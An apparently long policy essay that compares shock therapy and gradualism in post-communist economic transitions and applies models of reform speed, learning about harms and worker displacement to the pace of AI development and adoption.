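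Voters in this model can repeal a reform once they know its effects, so a bad one does not last. But if they reject a good one at the start, they never find out that it was good. A government that briefly has the public's trust can overcome this bias towards the status quo. The example assumes that everybody knows the reform's total effect and is unsure only about who will gain. Roland thinks the early case for speed was wrong to assume this. Nobody knew in advance whether a country would end up closer to the West German miracle or the Weimar Republic. A government that uses its period of trust to impose a harmful reform meets little resistance until the harm is visible.

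A government may have two separate reasons to reform quickly. Its opportunity may soon close, or a half-reformed economy may be dangerous. Suppose it has ten reforms to pass and voters will stay patient for two years. At five reforms a year it finishes in time, so the voters' limited patience gives it no reason to go faster. At two a year it has passed only four when their patience runs out. If the half-reformed economy is dangerous, however, the government still has a reason to pass more than five a year. The two reasons can combine, because a government that misses its opportunity may leave the country stuck with a dangerous, half-reformed economy.

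The argument for a fast AI takeoff depends on danger making voters more willing to accept change. The closest equivalent of extraordinary politics would be the months after a serious AI accident, when they might accept strict rules they would normally reject. That would be a reason to pass laws quickly, but not to develop AI quickly.

### Reforms that depend on one another

Advocates of the big bang also argued that the reforms would fail if a government introduced them one at a time. Sachs and Lipton, in *Privatization in Eastern Europe*, called for "comprehensive action on three fronts": stabilisation, liberalisation and privatisation. If a government frees prices but keeps out imports, a state monopoly can charge what it likes. If it ends subsidies but keeps official prices, even well-run firms may go bankrupt because they have to sell below cost. Economists call reforms complementary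 when each makes the others work better.

Suppose that freeing prices and ending subsidies together would gain a country 10 a year, while either one alone would lose it 3 a year. If the government introduces them two years apart, the country loses 3 a year in between, and opponents can use those losses as evidence against the whole programme. Lipton and Sachs wrote *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe* (1990) as advisers to Solidarity, the movement behind Poland's new government. According to *Firm Restructuring and the Optimal Speed of Trade Reform* (1997), they attributed Poland's haste to fears that the reformers would lose credibility and that the old bureaucracy would recover its strength. The American Prospect quotes a similar warning from Sachs that the entire process could stall for years without a breakthrough in privatising large firms.

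Yet Sachs and Lipton considered privatisation the most difficult of the three tasks, and Poland's big bang left most of it for later. Advocates of speed therefore needed to show which reforms had to happen at the same time. The case for doing so is strongest for freeing prices and controlling money. Roland, a critic of the wider programme, reports little disagreement about using shock therapy to stop inflation where it is politically feasible.

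Roland and the economist Mathias Dewatripont used complementarity to argue for moving in stages. Suppose a farm reform is equally likely to be worth 4 or nothing, and can last only if the government later reforms industry at a cost of 3. If voters have to approve both together, they expect a gain of 2 and a cost of 3, so they refuse. If they can try the farm reform first and reverse it if it fails, they have reason to agree. If it succeeds, they accept the industrial reform because paying 3 lets them keep a gain of 4. The order matters because voters would at first see only a cost if the government began with industry.

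Roland also found a contradiction in the case for carrying out all reforms at once. Its advocates claimed that reforms depend so heavily on one another that a partial programme cannot work, but also that a partial programme might stall for a long time. If a partial programme cannot work, the country will soon have to complete or reverse it. Both claims can be true if partial reform harms the country as a whole but benefits a group strong enough to preserve it. The political scientist Joel Hellman later built a theory on this possibility.

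Supporters of the two strategies also disagree about whether reforms should be reversible. In the example, voters accept the farm reform because they can undo it if it fails. Advocates of the big bang wanted to use their opportunity to make reforms impossible to undo.

### What happens when markets are half free

The best-known model of the danger of partial reform comes from *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992). In the model, state and private firms compete for the same inputs under a partial reform like the one that began in Russia in 1988. Producers can sell to private firms at free prices but must charge state firms the official price.

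Suppose a state firm values a tonne of timber at 10 but by law can pay only 5. A private buyer values the same tonne at 6 and offers 5.50. The state firm cannot outbid this, so the supplier sells to the private buyer, and the economy loses 4, the difference between the two valuations. The supplier and the private buyer each gain only 0.50 compared with a sale at the official price. If the state firm cannot finish its own products without the timber, the firms that buy from it suffer too.

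Under full planning, officials would have sent the timber to the state firm, and in a fully free market, the firm would have outbid the private buyer. The timber goes to the wrong place only when the private buyer can bid freely and the state firm cannot, so moving halfway to a market can be worse than not moving at all. In this model, the harm ends once the government either frees the price the state firm pays or restores control over deliveries. The model therefore supports keeping this kind of partial reform brief, but it does not show that every gradual reform causes the same loss.

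A government can avoid the loss by freeing only part of production. In *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, Lau, Qian and Roland analysed dual-track pricing, which China used for industry in the 1980s. Suppose a timber supplier owes a state firm 100 tonnes at 5 each and can produce 120. The state firm still gets its 100 tonnes at 5 each, and each is worth 10 to it. The supplier can sell the other 20 to anyone, and will if the market price covers the cost of producing them. Economists call such a reform "Pareto-improving" because nobody is worse off than under the plan and some people are better off.

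Timber can still move to better uses if the state firm is allowed to resell it. If the state firm values a tonne at 7 and a private firm would pay 9, the state firm can sell it for 8, and both gain. The state firm still benefits from the cheap timber it was allotted under the old plan, but market trading determines who uses it. Because people keep what they had before, they have less reason to resist the reform.

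In Lau and colleagues' model, the dual track succeeds only if the original plan is feasible and the state keeps enforcing it. If the supplier can divert the 100 tonnes without punishment, the dual track turns into the half-free market that Murphy and colleagues described. The two models are therefore more compatible than their opposite policy lessons suggest. Both have official and free prices side by side, but suppliers obey the delivery orders only in Lau and colleagues' model.

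Che and Facchini, in *Dual Track Reforms*, found that the dual track can also fail if officials had fixed prices but not quantities under the old system. Traders who expect a higher free price next year can then buy cheaply now and store the goods, so ordinary buyers lose supplies that the old system would have given them. They concluded that the dual track remains attractive only where the government had controlled both prices and quantities.

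Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, objects that the model ignores the profits people made by buying goods at low prices in the state sector and selling them at market prices. Bramall traces much of China's wealth inequality to this trade. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a reform can make people with the right connections very rich without leaving anyone poorer than before. But the model leaves out what those people may later do with their money.

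### Learning from a first step

The main economic argument for gradualism is that a government can learn before it commits itself. *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1991) models a government that wants workers to leave unproductive state firms but needs their approval. Some workers have good prospects elsewhere and others do not, and only the workers know which group they belong to. To win everyone's consent at once, the government has to offer every worker a payment large enough to persuade those with the worst prospects. A smaller payment attracts only workers who would do well elsewhere, and the others keep their jobs for the time being.

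Gradualism becomes the best strategy when these payments strain the budget enough to make a partial reform better than a full one. But winning every vote along the way does not prove that a gradual reform served the voters. In the model, a government that controls the agenda can win majority votes for plans that hurt most workers over time by threatening to form a different majority for the next proposal. Workers accept a poor offer now to avoid a worse one later.

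Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, added doubt about whether the reform would succeed. Suppose a reform is as likely to succeed as to fail. If the government carries it out all at once, success is worth 10 and failure brings a loss of 8, including the cost of undoing the reform. Moving in stages delays the benefits, so success is worth only 9. But if the first step reveals a failure, the government can undo that step at a total loss of 2.

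| Strategy | If the reform succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | +10 | −8 | 1 |
| A first step that reveals the result | +9 | −2 | 3.5 |
| A first step that reveals nothing | +9 | −8 | 0.5 |

Gradualism's only advantage is that the government can stop early. If the first step reveals nothing about whether the reform will work, the government completes the reform anyway and takes the full loss if it fails. Gradualism is then slightly worse than the big bang, because the delay has no benefit.

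Gradualism can be the better choice even if the first step reveals little. If that step exposes one in six bad programmes and never makes a good one look bad, gradualism and the big bang are both worth 1. If it exposes more, gradualism is better. But if the reforms depend on one another, as Sachs argued, a good programme may look like a failure when only half of it is in place. Even if the first step exposes every bad programme, the big bang is better if the government mistakenly abandons more than about 45 percent of the good ones.

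The best pace also depends on the reform's prior chance of success. With a fully informative first step, the big bang is better only if that chance is above about 86 percent. Below that, a trial is worth the delay. The example also shows why gradual reforms are easier to start, a result from the 1995 paper. The big bang is better than doing nothing only if the chance of success is above 44 percent, while an informative first step is worth taking at any chance above about 18 percent.

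Businesses also have to decide whether to trust the reform. An investor who builds a factory during a big bang may lose the money if the government soon reverses course, so the investor may do better to wait. Dewatripont and Roland argue that gradualism may encourage more investment because there is less to gain from waiting. In an earlier version of the paper, Dewatripont and Roland (1993) also argued that this investment could make a later reversal less likely, because more people would have a stake in the reform.

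According to *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, both the big bang and gradualism aim to make reform irreversible. The big bang uses speed to limit what a successor government can do, while gradualism tries to build support for the next reform at each stage. A government wants to be able to undo a mistake but also to prevent its opponents from undoing a success, and it usually has to act before it knows whether a reform is a mistake or a success.

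Galiani, Torre and Torrens warn that deliberately increasing the losses from reversal is a risky way to protect a reform, because opponents may reverse it anyway and impose the larger losses on everyone. In the example, raising the loss from failure from 8 to 12 lowers the value of the big bang from 1 to −1. Making a reform permanent is worthwhile only if the government has good reason to think it is the right one. Roland considers Russia's mass privatisation a case in which a government locked in a bad result.

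### Learning about the harms of AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it will never come. If it does come, the damage is greater when the technology is more capable, and some sectors may be unable to switch back.

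A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now is larger than

μλη × the long-run loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is its rate of arrival per year if one is coming, and η is the chance that a sector using the new technology cannot go back. The case for waiting depends on this irreversibility. If η is zero, every sector could go back and escape the damage, so the expected loss is zero and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology produces more.

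In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20 percent, the expected wait for it is 20 years, and half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. Damage in each sector ranges from one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

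Under this rule, the most dangerous sectors should wait longer when the technology improves faster, because a disaster would do much more damage. The safest sectors should start sooner, after about 9 years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one. Private firms would switch too early in every sector where they do not bear all the damage from a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology or keeping it out of the most harmful sectors until the risk is low enough.

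The model is about deployment and takes the rate at which the technology improves as given, so it does not show whether a laboratory should build better AI systems more slowly. It also assumes that a society still using the old technology is safe, which leaves out state risk, the main reason for wanting a fast takeoff.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks what happens if harms become visible only through use. Suppose there are two periods, and in each, full adoption is worth 1 but causes damage of 4 if AI turns out to be harmful. The chance of harm is 30 percent, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, the expected value in each period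 is 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, so society should not adopt AI.

Now suppose that full adoption reveals by the end of the first period whether AI is harmful, and that society can then abandon it. The first period still has an expected loss of 0.2. But society continues only if AI is safe, so the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and adopting AI immediately is worth 0.43 overall. Because it can learn this way, society should adopt at full speed a technology that it should otherwise reject.

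If society cannot abandon AI, full adoption at the start has an expected loss of 0.38. A smaller trial can still make sense when the risk is only slightly too high. With a 26 percent chance of harm and the same benefits and damage, the best starting scale is a little under half of full adoption. For a planner who already expects AI to be beneficial, irreversibility is a reason to start smaller. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about how people learn, but agrees that irreversible adoption calls for more care.

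Laboratory testing works best when a system behaves much the same after release as it did in the test. Gans points out that testing may miss effects that appear only when many people change their behaviour, such as those of a new social media algorithm. A limited release can teach us things about these harms that another year of testing would not. But Gans wrote mainly about dangers such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and learning from use doesn't help with a catastrophe after which nobody can withdraw the technology.

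### Jobs that disappear before others exist

A government can move workers out of state firms too fast even when it knows what kind of economy it wants. The economists Philippe Aghion and Olivier Blanchard modelled this problem in 1994. In their model, workers who lose their jobs at state firms stay unemployed until private firms hire them. Higher unemployment lets private firms hire at lower wages, which encourages them to create jobs. But it also leaves fewer people in work to pay for more people on benefits, and the resulting taxes make hiring less profitable.

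A simple version of their model gives the number of private jobs created each year, H, as a share of the labour force:

H = a × U/(U + ac) × (y − rc − b/(1 − U))

U is the unemployment rate, y is what a private worker produces, b is the unemployment benefit, and r is the interest rate. The number a measures how strongly firms respond to profit, and c measures how much better off a worker has to be in a job than out of one. The table uses the invented values y = 1, b = 0.45, r = 0.1, a = 0.2 and c = 0.5.

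| Unemployment | Private jobs created each year, as a share of the labour force |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 4.6% |
| 40% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 0.8% |

If state firms shed 4 percent of the labour force each year, unemployment settles a little below 8 percent, where private firms create jobs as fast as state firms cut them. If state firms shed 10 percent a year, private firms can never keep up. Unemployment passes 40 percent after about seven years, by which time private hiring has fallen well below its peak. Above roughly 53 percent, hiring stops altogether. If the government stopped the closures before that point, unemployment would fall again, but beyond it the transition would be stuck.

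The best rate of closure depends on who pays for the unemployed. Cutting the unemployment benefit to 0.35 raises the peak rate of private job creation from 5.2 to 6.9 percent, but makes unemployment harder to bear. Outside money also helps. Roland says East Germany followed the policy of rapid closure most thoroughly, and West German taxpayers could pay for much of it. A country without such support would have to pay from its own shrinking tax base.

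Advocates of speed can reply that keeping workers in loss-making firms costs money too. Taxpayers fund any subsidies, and the workers produce less than they might elsewhere. Roland describes an alternative in which the government stops the state sector from growing, limits its subsidies and lets new private firms attract its workers. This works only if the government can limit the subsidies in practice. If state managers can always obtain more money, the loss-making firms may never close.

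Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi found a related problem with automation. Workers who lose their jobs need time to move into other occupations, and many cannot borrow enough to maintain their spending while they do. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how quickly to automate. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government unable to insure the workers fully should slow automation, even if it cares only about efficiency. The result holds even if the job losses are temporary, but the reason to slow down weakens as workers find new jobs.

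*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a paper from the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, compares economies that eventually automate the same share of jobs at different speeds. If AI eventually replaces 40 percent of jobs, doubling the speed of adoption raises the peak rate of displacement from, say, 2 percent of the workforce a year to 4 percent. Displaced workers enter retraining, which has limited capacity. The paper focuses on the permanent losses that occur when queues grow, wages in the remaining occupations fall, and some workers give up looking for work and never return.

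In one simulation, 91.5 percent of the working-age population eventually works in jobs that AI cannot do if adoption is slow, compared with 83.5 percent if it is fast. Wages in those jobs are lower under fast adoption for about 33 years, because retrained workers arrive sooner, but higher after that, because fewer people compete for the work. They end at about 85 percent of their starting level under fast adoption and 80 percent under slow adoption. Comparing only final wages would make fast adoption look better for workers, because it leaves out the decades of lower wages and the smaller share of people in these jobs.

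Levy Yeyati finds that firms adopt AI faster than is best for society because they ignore how each layoff strains retraining for everyone else. More retraining capacity raises the best speed, especially if a government builds it before job losses peak. Private hiring plays a similar role in Aghion and Blanchard's model. In both cases the safe pace depends on how many workers the rest of the economy can absorb, so a government can spend money on absorbing them instead of slowing the change.

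The strength of Levy Yeyati's result depends on assuming that leaving the workforce is permanent and more costly than unemployment. If discouraged workers returned when wages rose, faster adoption would do less lasting damage. The basic model also fixes the final share of automated jobs, so faster adoption brings the gains forward but doesn't increase them. It leaves out wage gains that higher productivity might bring during the transition, and Levy Yeyati says this overstates the case for slowing adoption. In an extension where AI also creates new kinds of work, the best speed is higher if those jobs appear quickly, but wages still fall unless there are enough of them to absorb the retrained workers.

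## What the record shows on output and deaths

Output fell in all 25 countries in Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union that began to replace central planning around 1990. According to the IMF (2000), the average economy had shrunk by more than 40 percent by its lowest point, far more than economists had expected.

Losses varied widely around that average. The Russian economist Popov wrote in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism* (2000) that East European economies lost 20 to 30 percent of their output over three or four years. In some former Soviet republics, output fell for seven years in a row, to less than half its old level. Advocates of shock therapy attribute the difference largely to the speed of reform. If they are right, the record supports premise 2 of the argument for a fast AI transition, that going faster does not add more harm than it prevents by shortening the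 transition.

### How economists measure speed

The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which governments founded in 1991 to finance the transition, gives each country yearly scores for privatisation, prices, trade, banking and competition policy. A score of 1 means little or no change from central planning, and 4.3 means the country meets the standards of an industrialised market economy. At the World Bank, Martha de Melo, Cevdet Denizer and Alan Gelb scored each country's liberalisation from 0 to 1 every year and added up the scores. Both sets of scores depend on expert judgement.

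A high score shows how far reform went but not how fast. A government that reaches 3 on the EBRD scale in two years gets the same score as one that takes ten. The World Bank's running total has a similar problem. After six years, a gradual reformer that scores 0.5 each year has a total of 3, and so does a government that does nothing for three years and then frees everything at once.

To separate speed from level, some economists fit an equation of this kind:

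growth this year = β × (change in the reform score this year) + δ × (last year's score) + other influences

Here β is the effect of reforming now, and δ is the effect of having reformed already. The two can have opposite signs. Selowsky and Martin, whose work Popov reviews, found that growth was higher where earlier reforms had accumulated but lower in the year of a new reform. Heybey and Murrell estimated positive effects for both, but neither was statistically significant, and the evidence for an effect of speed was especially weak. Many of the studies cited by advocates of shock therapy measure only the level of reform, not its speed.

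### The case that fast reformers did better

Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy (2016) give the fullest comparison in favour of speed in *25 Years of Reforms in Ex-Communist Countries*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. They count a country as a rapid reformer if its EBRD score rose by at least one point in the first three or four years. By that standard, rapid reformers had shorter recessions and recovered earlier. The share of people living on less than $2 a day stayed very low in Central Europe and the Baltic states but peaked above 40 percent in both groups of slower former Soviet republics.

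The table gives their figures for inequality and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The inequality figures are Gini coefficients, which run from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it.

| Country group | Gini, 1988–92 | Gini, 1993 | Gini, 2010 | Development index, 1990 | 2000 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
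| Central Europe | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Baltic states | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| South-eastern Europe | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Former Soviet, gradual reform | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Former Soviet, little reform | 0.25 | no figure | 0.35 | no figure | no figure | 0.72 |

The development index supports their argument. It rose by 0.11 in both Central Europe and the Baltic states between 1990 and 2012, but by only 0.05 among the gradual former Soviet reformers, where it was still below its 1990 level in 2000. Havrylyshyn and colleagues also write that income inequality grew far more in the slower countries. That was true in 1993, but by 2010 the Gini coefficient had risen by 0.11 in the Baltic states, 0.07 among the gradual former Soviet reformers and 0.10 among those that reformed little.

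A larger difficulty is separating the effects of speed from those of region. All the countries in the two slow groups had belonged to the Soviet Union, and none of those in Central Europe had. The Baltic states are the most useful exception, because they were former Soviet republics that reformed quickly, and they did much better than most of the others. But they had also been independent market economies until 1940, were among the richest Soviet republics and were close to Scandinavian investors and buyers.

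The classification also helps the case for speed. Slovenia and Croatia did not meet the one-point rule, but Havrylyshyn and colleagues count them as rapid because they started ahead and still scored at least as high as the rapid reformers by 1995. Slovenia, one of the region's strongest performers, therefore counts in favour of speed although it changed slowly. Russia's score rose about as fast as Poland's between 1991 and 1994, but Russia is classed as an "aborted big bang" because opponents forced Gaidar out and reversed some of his reforms.

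The distinction between sustained and aborted big bangs is reasonable for studying the effects of sustained reform. A government deciding how fast to start needs different evidence, because it cannot know whether its programme will last. The aborted programmes should count as evidence about fast reform if starting fast made them more likely to break down, but not if they would have broken down at any speed. The study's table lists six countries with a sustained big bang and five with an aborted one. It also lists Kazakhstan under both "aborted big bang" and "gradual reforms" and leaves out Kyrgyzstan, a fast reformer with a very deep slump.

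Havrylyshyn and colleagues acknowledge one result that doesn't fit. The former Soviet countries that reformed least did slightly better economically than those that reformed gradually. Turkmenistan had gas to sell, and Belarus received Russian subsidies worth 10 to 20 percent of its output, but the study still calls the pattern an unresolved puzzle. Half-finished reform could be worse than either extreme, as in the model of Murphy and colleagues, or the extent of reform could have mattered less than gas, cotton and subsidies.

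According to the study, the fast reformers succeeded because politicians who were committed to markets freed prices quickly and later built courts, regulators and sound banks. Politicians who hoped to profit from the old system delayed both. If so, speed is partly a sign of a government's intentions, and a reluctant government that was forced to move faster might not have achieved the same results.

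### The defence of Poland's big bang

In *Fast and Furious vs. Slow and Gentle* (*Studies in Logic, Grammar and Rhetoric*, 2025), Sieroń uses Poland to argue for fast reform. Polish income per person rose from 29 percent of the American level in 1990 to 60 percent in 2023, and from 61 percent of Hungary's level to 109 percent over the same period. Sieroń draws on Anders Åslund, a Swedish economist who advised the Russian government in the early 1990s and argues that the costs of transition were lowest where reform was fastest.

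Sieroń also argues that official figures exaggerate the slump. Managers under central planning overstated their output, and some of what they did produce was of little use. New private businesses often hid income from the tax office. According to one estimate he cites, Polish output fell by about 7 percent in 1990 and 1991, rather than the official 18 percent. Another suggests total consumption fell by only about 3 percent in 1990, even without counting the hours people no longer spent in queues.

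These corrections make reform look less damaging everywhere. They support the case for fast reform only if they are larger for fast reformers than for slow ones. Ukraine and other slow reformers also had large underground economies, so their official slumps may be exaggerated just as much, or more.

Conclusions about the speed of reform depend heavily on how countries are classified, as Hungary shows. Sieroń treats it as a gradual reformer because it had been loosening central planning since 1968, and notes that it suffered about as much after 1989 as Poland or Czechoslovakia. Havrylyshyn and colleagues count it as a rapid reformer. By Sieroń's account, Poland had the smallest fall in output apart from Slovenia, which most economists call gradual. He also concedes that Poland was slow in several respects. Inflation did not drop below 10 percent until the end of 1998, the budget deficit was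 back at 6 percent of output in 1992, energy prices rose in steps and privatisation took many years. Poland is therefore good evidence for freeing most prices and opening trade at once, but provides little evidence either way about doing everything at once.

Some popular versions of the argument use wrong figures. *In Defence of Shock Therapy* (Basharzad, 2025), a post for the European free-market think-tank network EPICENTER, claims that shock-therapy countries grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1989 and 1994, while gradualist economies shrank by 13.2 percent a year. The figures come from the World Bank study by de Melo, Denizer and Gelb, where they are averages for 1993 and 1994 only. Growth of 1.7 percent a year for five years would have left the fast group about 9 percent richer in 1994 than in 1989, but all its members had been through a recession.

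With the years corrected, the averages compare one group's recovery with the other's slump. By 1993 Poland was in its fourth year of reform and growing again, while most former Soviet republics were in their second year and their output was still falling sharply. Basharzad also names Estonia as a shock-therapy country, but the World Bank's top group leaves out Estonia and includes Slovenia and Hungary. The gap between the groups was real, but these figures don't show how large it was over the whole slump or how much of it came from the speed of reform.

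### Initial conditions and reverse causation

Popov's explanation starts with Soviet planners, who had built too many arms factories and too much heavy industry for a market economy and had the republics trade with one another on terms that made no commercial sense. When a government freed prices, these businesses lost customers at once, while new firms needed years to find capital, premises and workers. The more misplaced industry a country had, the more output it would lose at the start, whatever its policy.

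Popov compared 28 countries, including China, Vietnam and Mongolia, and found that initial conditions alone accounted for more than 60 percent of the differences in their output. Once he controlled for those conditions, liberalisation had no statistically significant effect. Inflation and the strength of the state still mattered, and including them raised the share of the differences explained to over 85 percent.

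He also found that the apparent link between liberalisation and output came from differences between two regions. East European countries had liberalised more and lost less output than former Soviet ones, but within each region there was no correlation. If every East European country had lost 25 percent of its output and every former Soviet country 50 percent, regardless of policy, and most of the fast reformers were East European, a chart of all the countries would still suggest that faster reform had reduced the losses.

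A 1996 study by Åslund, Peter Boone and Simon Johnson had similar results, although Åslund favours fast reform. According to Popov, it found that war damage and membership of the rouble zone, the group of countries still using the Soviet currency, explained far more than liberalisation or inflation did.

A deep slump may also cause slow reform, because a government that faces mass factory closures has good reason to delay the next step. This would bias the comparison in favor of fast reform. But Poland moved fast partly because hyperinflation left it little choice, and if countries in the worst trouble reform fastest, the bias runs the other way.

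The sequel, *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered* (Popov, 2007), measures a country's distortions as a share of its output, adding together excess defence spending, an abnormal mix of industries, unusually low or high trade, and trade with other planned economies. In most of its equations, each extra percentage point of distortion goes with a 0.5 to 0.7 percent lower ratio of 1996 output to 1989 output. For a country with 30 points more distortion than its neighbour, that ratio would be roughly 14 to 19 percent lower.

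Popov also softens his earlier conclusion in the sequel. He still finds no benefit from liberalisation during the slump, and thinks fast reform probably deepened it. During the recovery, however, he finds that liberalisation begins to raise growth and the old distortions stop mattering. On the other side of the debate, Havrylyshyn and colleagues similarly complain that studies from the 1990s covered only the bad years.

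Popov's results have weaknesses too. He had 28 countries and up to seven explanatory variables, so a few unusual cases could change the answer. Some variables describe what happened during the transition. Government revenue, for example, may fall because output has fallen. And if fast reform works by bringing inflation down sooner, an equation that controls for inflation will leave out part of its benefit. His best predictor among the institutional measures is a rule-of-law index divided by a democracy index, an unusual measure he chose partly because it fitted the data well.

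The IMF (1999) had taken the opposite view. It accepted that initial conditions mattered but thought policy differences mattered more for growth, and noted that growth had come sooner where governments controlled inflation. It also warned that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia were growing fast partly because wars had left them with so little.

In *Growth, Initial Conditions, Law and Speed of Privatization in Transition Countries* (2006), Sergio Godoy and Joseph Stiglitz looked specifically at the speed of privatisation. Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the World Bank, was already a prominent critic of shock therapy. Using more years of data than earlier studies, they found that countries that privatised faster grew more slowly, while better legal institutions went with faster growth. This evidence is also limited, because there were few countries to study and it is difficult to separate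 privatisation from everything else that governments were doing.

Their result can be true even if Havrylyshyn and colleagues are right about freeing prices and trade. Poland and Slovenia both delayed selling large state firms, and both economies were recovering by 1993 or 1994.

### What hundreds of estimates show

Because so many studies conflicted, some economists began to analyze their results together. *Does reform work?* (Babecký and Campos, 2011) collected more than 500 estimates of the effect of reform on growth from 46 papers. About a third were positive and statistically significant, a third were negative and significant, and a third were not significant. Papers that accounted for institutions and initial conditions were less likely to report a clear benefit, as Popov's argument would predict.

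*Does reform work?* (Babetskii and Campos, 2007), an earlier version, covers 321 estimates from 43 papers and shows why the papers disagree. About half of the estimates for the year of the reform were positive, but the share rose to about 80 percent when the effects of earlier years were included. Papers that measured reform by its speed were more likely to find harm. Opening the economy to foreign trade was the only type of reform with consistently positive results. Privatisation tended to look harmful, though that finding disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

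Academic authors were less likely than other authors to report a benefit from reform, but the difference also faded when Babetskii and Campos controlled for how the papers measured reform. Papers that tried to correct for reverse causation were somewhat more likely to find that reform helped. That result was not robust either, but it is weak evidence against the view that reform only appeared to help because slumps delayed it.

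Reform could still have had an effect even though the estimates split a third each way, because many of them measure different things and several may come from one paper. In *Structural Reforms and Economic Growth*, Babecký and Havránek (2013) separated 245 short-run estimates from 292 long-run ones, drawn from 60 papers. They found that a typical reform lowered growth by about 0.4 percentage points in the first year and raised it by about 0.3 points a year in the long run. For trade and currency reforms, the early fall in growth was about 20 percent smaller than average and the later gain about 40 percent larger.

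Suppose a government plans four reforms, each with these average effects on output. If it makes all four in the first year, output is 1.6 percent below its old path after one year and 2 percent above it after four. If it makes one a year, output is never more than about 0.5 percent below the old path, but it is only 0.2 percent above it after four years. Output falls further at first under the fast programme, but by the end of the second year it is higher than under the gradual one.

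That calculation assumes that making four reforms at once costs no more than making them separately. If making them together tripled the first-year cost, the fast programme would be 1.2 percent below the old path after four years and would never catch up with the slow one. The break-even point is a little over double the original first-year cost. The value of k in the hazard formula is uncertain for the same reason, since harm per step may or may not rise with speed. Babecký and Havránek estimated the cost of an average reform, which doesn't show how costs grow when a government makes many reforms at once.

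### Countries that fit neither theory

Several countries' results are hard to reconcile with one theory or the other. Estonia freed its prices, opened its borders to imports and adopted a new currency tied to the German mark in 1992. Output in Estonia and the other two Baltic states fell by 36 to 60 percent in the early 1990s, and in 1996 it was still at least 31 percent below its earlier peak, according to Popov. Uzbekistan, which kept many controls, lost only 18 percent of its output between 1990 and 1995 and then began to grow.

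By 2004 or 2005 both Estonia and Uzbekistan had passed their 1989 output, but the gain per person was much larger in Estonia because its population had shrunk while Uzbekistan's had grown by more than a quarter. Uzbekistan's slump was mild enough that an observer in 1996 could have called gradualism the clear winner. Its experience shows that slow reform need not bring disaster. However, Uzbekistan had cotton and gold that it could sell abroad with little restructuring, so Estonia might not have had the same result from reforming slowly.

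Kyrgyzstan is harder for advocates of fast reform to explain. It liberalised early, introduced its own currency in 1993 and in 1998 became the first former Soviet republic to join the World Trade Organization. Yet its output roughly halved by 1995 and was still below its 1989 level in 2004. Poor initial conditions explain a good deal of this, since the country is mountainous and far from rich markets, and it had depended on money from Moscow. But supporters of shock therapy who accept this explanation for Kyrgyzstan must also accept that initial conditions account for some of Poland's success.

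Mongolia also privatised and freed prices quickly in the early 1990s, just as it lost Soviet aid worth around 30 percent of its output. Its economy shrank by about a fifth before growth returned in 1994. The slump was mild for a fast reformer that had lost so much aid, perhaps because herding needed less rebuilding than heavy industry. Popov (2009) warns in *Lessons from the Transition Economies* that what worked in Slovenia should not be expected to work in Mongolia.

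Slovenia lowered inflation gradually and privatised slowly, yet its slump was one of the mildest. Gradualism worked there under conditions that most of the region lacked. Slovenia was the richest republic of Yugoslavia, already sold much of its output in the West, and had firms with experience of something close to a market.

Vietnam may be the best test of price liberalisation alone, because it did not rush to sell its state firms and the ruling party kept control of the administration. In 1989, shortly before Poland's big bang, its government freed most prices at once and made the currency convertible. Industry outside the oil sector shrank by 6 percent that year and did not grow the next, but farm output rose strongly and the whole economy kept growing by 5 or 6 percent a year. Freeing prices overnight therefore does not by itself cause a collapse. China, also largely rural and under communist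 rule, did well too, but it avoided a slump by freeing prices much more slowly, through dual-track pricing.

Finland provides a comparison from outside the communist world. It was a market economy, but it traded heavily with the Soviet Union and fell into a deep recession when that trade collapsed. Challet, Solomon and Yaari (2018), in *The universal shape of economic recession and recovery after a shock*, fitted one curve to Finland and 22 other countries, most of them formerly communist:

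W(t) = W₀ [f·e^(λ₊t) + (1 − f)·e^(λ₋t)]

W is output, f is the share of the economy that grows at rate λ₊, and the rest changes at the negative rate λ₋. For Finland, about 77 percent of the economy grew by 1.2 percent a quarter while the other 23 percent shrank by about 18 percent a quarter. Total output on this curve falls for two years, to about 10 percent below its starting point, and then recovers as the shrinking part becomes too small to offset growth in the rest.

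A country can therefore suffer a long dip without changing its economic system, although Finland also had a banking crisis. The date of a comparison matters because two countries following the same curve will look very different if one started two years earlier. Challet and colleagues found that Uzbekistan and Belarus followed curves similar to those of Lithuania and Latvia, despite the gap in reform. But a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit many dips without identifying their causes.

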